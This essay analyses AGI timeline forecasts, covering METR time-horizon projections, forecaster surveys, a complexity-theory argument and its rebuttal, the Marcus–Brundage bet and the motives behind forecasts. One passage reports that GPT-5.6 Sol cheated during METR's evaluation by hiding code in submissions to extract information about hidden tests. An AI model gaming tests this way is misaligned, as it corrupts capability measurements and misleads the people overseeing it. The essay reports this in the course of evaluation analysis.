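A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

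The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR revised its tasks and found that the doubling time depended heavily on the starting year: 196 days counting from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024 (METR 2026). Someone arguing for a doubling time of either four months or seven can therefore find support in the same data.

### Projecting from one model

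Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. With a doubling time of d months, the time until models reach a longer target is

months = d × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, ten times the 50% horizon. That horizon would have to double 3.3 times to reach a month, which would take 13 months at the fast rate and 23 at the slow one. The 80% horizon starts at 3.1 hours and would have to double 5.7 times. The table starts from May 2026 and uses a 2,000-hour working year.

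| Success rate | Length of task | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | One working month | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 80% | One working month | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| 50% | One working year | September 2028 | June 2030 |
| 80% | One working year | June 2029 | October 2031 |

The date for month-long tasks moves by more than two years, although every row uses the same model and assumes that the trend continues.

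A forecast also depends on whether a "week" or "month" of work means calendar time or working hours. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox starts from a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 and assumes it doubles every seven months. He expects models to handle a week's work in 2028, a month's in 2029 and a year's in 2031. These dates fit a 168-hour week, which includes nights and weekends. With a 40-hour week, the same calculation gives week-long tasks in early 2027.

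Even 80% is a low success rate for an employee. If the curve through Mythos Preview's two figures held at higher success rates, the model's 99% horizon would be only about four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result, but it expects them to grow at a similar rate.

### What METR calls unreliable

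When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so the 50% projection starts at the limit of what METR could reliably measure. Few of its tasks were hard enough to test the newest models. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated how long the other 26 would take.

The uncertainty was large even for horizons well below 16 hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The top of that interval is 2.1 doublings above the bottom, which would shift a projected date by about 8 months at the fast rate and 15 at the slow one.

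Cheating can also make a model's horizon hard to determine. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update that includes longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

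### Whether the trend will continue

METR finds that an exponential curve fits its earlier data much better than a straight line. But the first half of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, and data from that half can't show where the curve will level off.

An early 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that the recent fast pace of progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of companies' spending on computing. A company that uses 1% of its computing for this training can increase the amount tenfold without much effect on its budget. Once the share reaches 50%, the company can at most double the amount before it needs more computing overall. The post still gave a median of three years to AGI, so someone can expect a slowdown and still think AGI is near.

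The trend could also speed up if AI systems help build their successors. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for this effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that scores on the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain.

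Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's other cautions. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident about this. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

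Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Both could be partly right, since a company can also spend more on staff and experiments.

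### Whether long tasks are what AGI needs

METR says even an eight-hour time horizon would not mean AI can automate every job. People in its tests work like new hires who don't know the project, so an experienced employee would often finish sooner. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and results that software can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and less definite goals.

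Time horizons have also grown outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends that started from very different levels. A model might therefore handle a day of programming but only minutes of some other work.

In its November update, METR tried to measure models' judgement by asking them to design new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But within a year, the best models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, so their judgement seems to be improving too.

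The sharpest criticism of the trend comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses data from inside AI companies. Naam calculates that on tasks from the companies' own staff, models succeed 80% of the time when tasks are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Projections from METR's chart give lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than those projections predict.

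Part of this gap comes from how people measure the time. Naam notes that an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR hired, which could reduce the gap at OpenAI from a factor of 33 to about three. Employees may also give a better model harder work, so progress would look slower than it is. Still, the employees' tasks are work that people wanted done, including the AI research that a feedback loop would have to speed up. If the factor of 33 were simply a delay, it would equal five doublings, or 20 to 35 months. If the internal figure keeps growing more slowly, the delay will be longer.

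### Current forecasts, with their definitions

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting world events, and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts a series of milestones. The first is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) gives the dates that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland forecast in early 2026. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, and those below are from July 2026.

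| Forecaster | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| FRI experts | Most of the panel agrees that an AI on the market beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| FRI superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes a text-based Turing test, a language test and a school maths exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
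| Metaculus, "general" AI | One system passes a two-hour Turing test and tests of knowledge and coding, and can assemble a complicated model car | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |

FRI's dates assume that the panel will agree before 2100, a condition that is easy to miss. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance is roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The experts were also predicting what other panellists would say, so someone who expects stubborn colleagues should give a later date. According to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, FRI revised an earlier report on the panel after readers objected to how it had framed a question of this kind.

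In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, several forecast dates moved much closer. Kokotajlo wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months. Mother Jones calls such dates outliers even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect the extreme risks to be years away. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the dates should move closer but puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

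### Why the dates are decades apart

Much of the difference between Kokotajlo's and FRI's dates comes from their milestones. Kokotajlo's date is for an automated coder, while FRI's definition requires a system that can do the work of a good lawyer, teacher or sales manager. An automated coder could arrive in 2028 without meeting FRI's definition, so both dates could be correct.

They could not both be correct if automated coding quickly led to everything else. People with early dates generally expect a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting systems soon learn the remaining jobs. Someone who doubts that loop has to allow time for AI to learn each kind of work, including work whose results nobody can check quickly. Cost and politics also matter. FRI's definition includes a price limit, while the AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if only technical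 limits slowed development.

The FRI panel also seems to expect METR's trend to slow. Its median expert thought models would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, and its median superforecaster said 2028. If the trend continued from Mythos Preview, models would get there between late 2026 and early 2027. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and Mythos Preview nearly reached that before the survey closed.

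In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, about three-quarters of respondents doubted that scaling up existing approaches would be enough to produce AGI. This counts against any forecast that relies on scale alone, but AGI could still be near if someone soon finds the missing method. Demis Hassabis's forecast of AGI in 2028 or 2029 rests on roughly that view.

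Individual forecasts also change a good deal. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is reasonable, but a plan that depends on the exact year shouldn't rely heavily on a date that moves by a year or more in a few months.

### A proof that learning human-like cognition is intractable

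*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical argument that learning human-like cognition from data is intractable, meaning that the time any method needs grows so fast with the size of the problem that large cases become impossible to solve in practice. If the argument is correct, it rules out the current approach without any need to extrapolate trends.

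**The problem.** They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw samples from a distribution D, and each sample pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance would:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that would be human-like in situation s. A behaviour picked at random would be human-like with probability |B_s| ÷ |B|. The extra margin ε(n) can shrink, but not too quickly, as n, the size of a situation's description, increases.

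A reduction shows that a problem is hard by showing that a fast solution to it would also solve another problem known to be hard. The other problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of bits, each with an answer of 0 or 1, and must say which of two things is true: either a short program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. If Ingenia had a fast method, someone could give her the strings as "situations" and the answers as "behaviours", then test her program on new samples. If the program beat a coin toss, there must be a short program that predicts the answers, and if her method kept failing, there is no such program.

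Complexity theorists have shown that, under standard assumptions, Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so Ingenia can't have a fast method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that real engineers, who work under worse conditions, can't have one either.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) finds the flaw in the reduction. Ingenia's task was to learn from human behaviour, but the reduction allows her data to come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof shows only that no method works on all of these distributions, so a method could still work well on human behaviour.

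He illustrates this by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same proof would then imply that a machine can't learn to label the photographs, yet computers have learned to do so. It would even imply that a machine can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones. Machines can learn these tasks because the data have structure, and human situations and behaviour have structure too. A person playing chess, for example, nearly always makes a legal move.

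Defenders of the proof might point out that people can carry out algorithms with unpredictable output, such as those used in cryptography. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run any algorithm at all in their heads. They usually write down intermediate steps, and a machine that sees those steps can predict the output more easily. Nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, so a machine's failure to do so wouldn't show that it lacks human-like intelligence.

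The theorem still holds as a result about learning in general. A talk report by Neerlandistiek (2024) states it with the qualifier "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers always make such assumptions when they design a network, and a good design can make a particular kind of data much easier to learn. Guerzhoy acknowledges that he hasn't shown that human behaviour is learnable. Repairing the proof would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

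Even a repaired proof might not apply to the systems in FRI's definition. An AI could outperform accountants without behaving like them, and developers now train models on automatic checks of the models' results as well as on human examples.

### Track records on both sides

People have been making overconfident predictions about AGI since at least the 1960s. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Minsky predicted that a machine would be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car within three to eight years. In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that an AI smarter than any one human would exist by about the end of 2025. Marcus bet against that forecast in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. The leading models of 2025 still couldn't store new memories, so Musk's date passed without such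 a system.

Sceptics have made bad predictions too. In 2022 Yann LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on top of it. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. Bender and Koller's prediction about coconut catapults also looks wrong now.

Cautious professional forecasters did no better on some tests. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025. One way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The superforecasters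 scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84. A single event can't show that either group is badly calibrated, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But most of these groups' errors about AI benchmarks have been underestimates of progress.

Enthusiasts have repeatedly predicted machines that can do everything too early, while sceptics and many experts have predicted success at particular tasks too late. A reader could reasonably expect both that models will pass the next hard test sooner than experts say and that AGI will take longer than company leaders say.

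Forecasts are easier to score when people write them down in advance with probabilities. *Hurtling through 2026* covers five fields, including mathematics and game design. For each, it names one task it gives AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one it gives AI about a 20% chance of doing. If these forecasts are well calibrated, AI should do about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones.

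### The Marcus–Brundage bet

In December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a public test. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and agree that doing eight would be strong evidence of generality:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes.
2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text.
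3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-quality books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays with little or no human help.
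9. Make Nobel-quality discoveries with little or no human help.
10. Convert proofs from ordinary mathematical writing into a form that software can check.

Ten separate systems wouldn't count, although developers may adapt one system to a task at modest cost. A panel of judges will decide. If AI succeeds at eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses; otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Offering odds of 10 to 1 normally implies confidence of at least 91%, but both men have promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charities.

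The judges have not ruled yet, and the evidence differs a lot between tasks. Models seem closest on task 10, since Astra formalised and checked a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, but the agreed test requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. On task 4, Astra beat the human baseline on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, but those games are much simpler than commercial ones. For task 9, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is surely important enough, but it probably fails the condition on human help because Alpöge steered the work.

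An executive at Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, praised Astra's legal work in OpenAI's announcement, according to Live Science. That is a business partner's opinion, and judging task 5 would require someone to check the cases. Good METR results don't show that a model can do task 6 either, because a model that succeeds 80% of the time doesn't reliably produce bug-free code. The other five tasks depend on the quality and accuracy of writing or on following a story, and judges can't assess any of these from fluency.

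Miles Brundage wins his bet with Gary Marcus if AI models complete eight of ten tasks. Four of the tasks require the skill of the very best people, so Brundage needs at least two of those even if models complete the other six. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but that forecast predates the 2026 results in mathematics. A reader of the bet complained that few people could write a prize-winning book. A system could fail this test and still match an ordinary person at most things, so a win for Marcus would not prove that AGI is far away.

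### When "wishful" is a fair charge

Critics often call short timelines wishful thinking or marketing. This is a claim about why someone holds a belief, and it needs evidence. The critic has to show that the person wants the conclusion and believes it because of that wish rather than because of evidence. Signs include a definition of AGI that changes after a disappointing result, or a habit of publishing only the favourable tests.

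AI companies clearly have this motive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR to study its progress. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary of the tests METR ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Mother Jones reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic while relying on the company's cooperation. Anthropic says it redacted the evidence to avoid helping other developers. That may be true, but outsiders still can't see the evidence.

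The charge fits some people badly. Kokotajlo described himself as "scared, sad, and angry" about his forecast, so he evidently doesn't want it to come true. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called on all the leading companies to slow down. If a cynic counts warnings as marketing, as well as boasts, because they advertise a powerful product, then nothing Amodei says could count against the charge. Sceptics can have motives too, such as protecting a reputation as a well-known critic of AI.

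A commercial interest is a reason to trust someone's word less, but it doesn't weaken evidence that others can check. Anthropic gains from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but outside groups have verified it. To assess the claim that AI has nearly doubled the company's pace of progress, the public has to rely on METR's judgement of data that Anthropic has mostly withheld.
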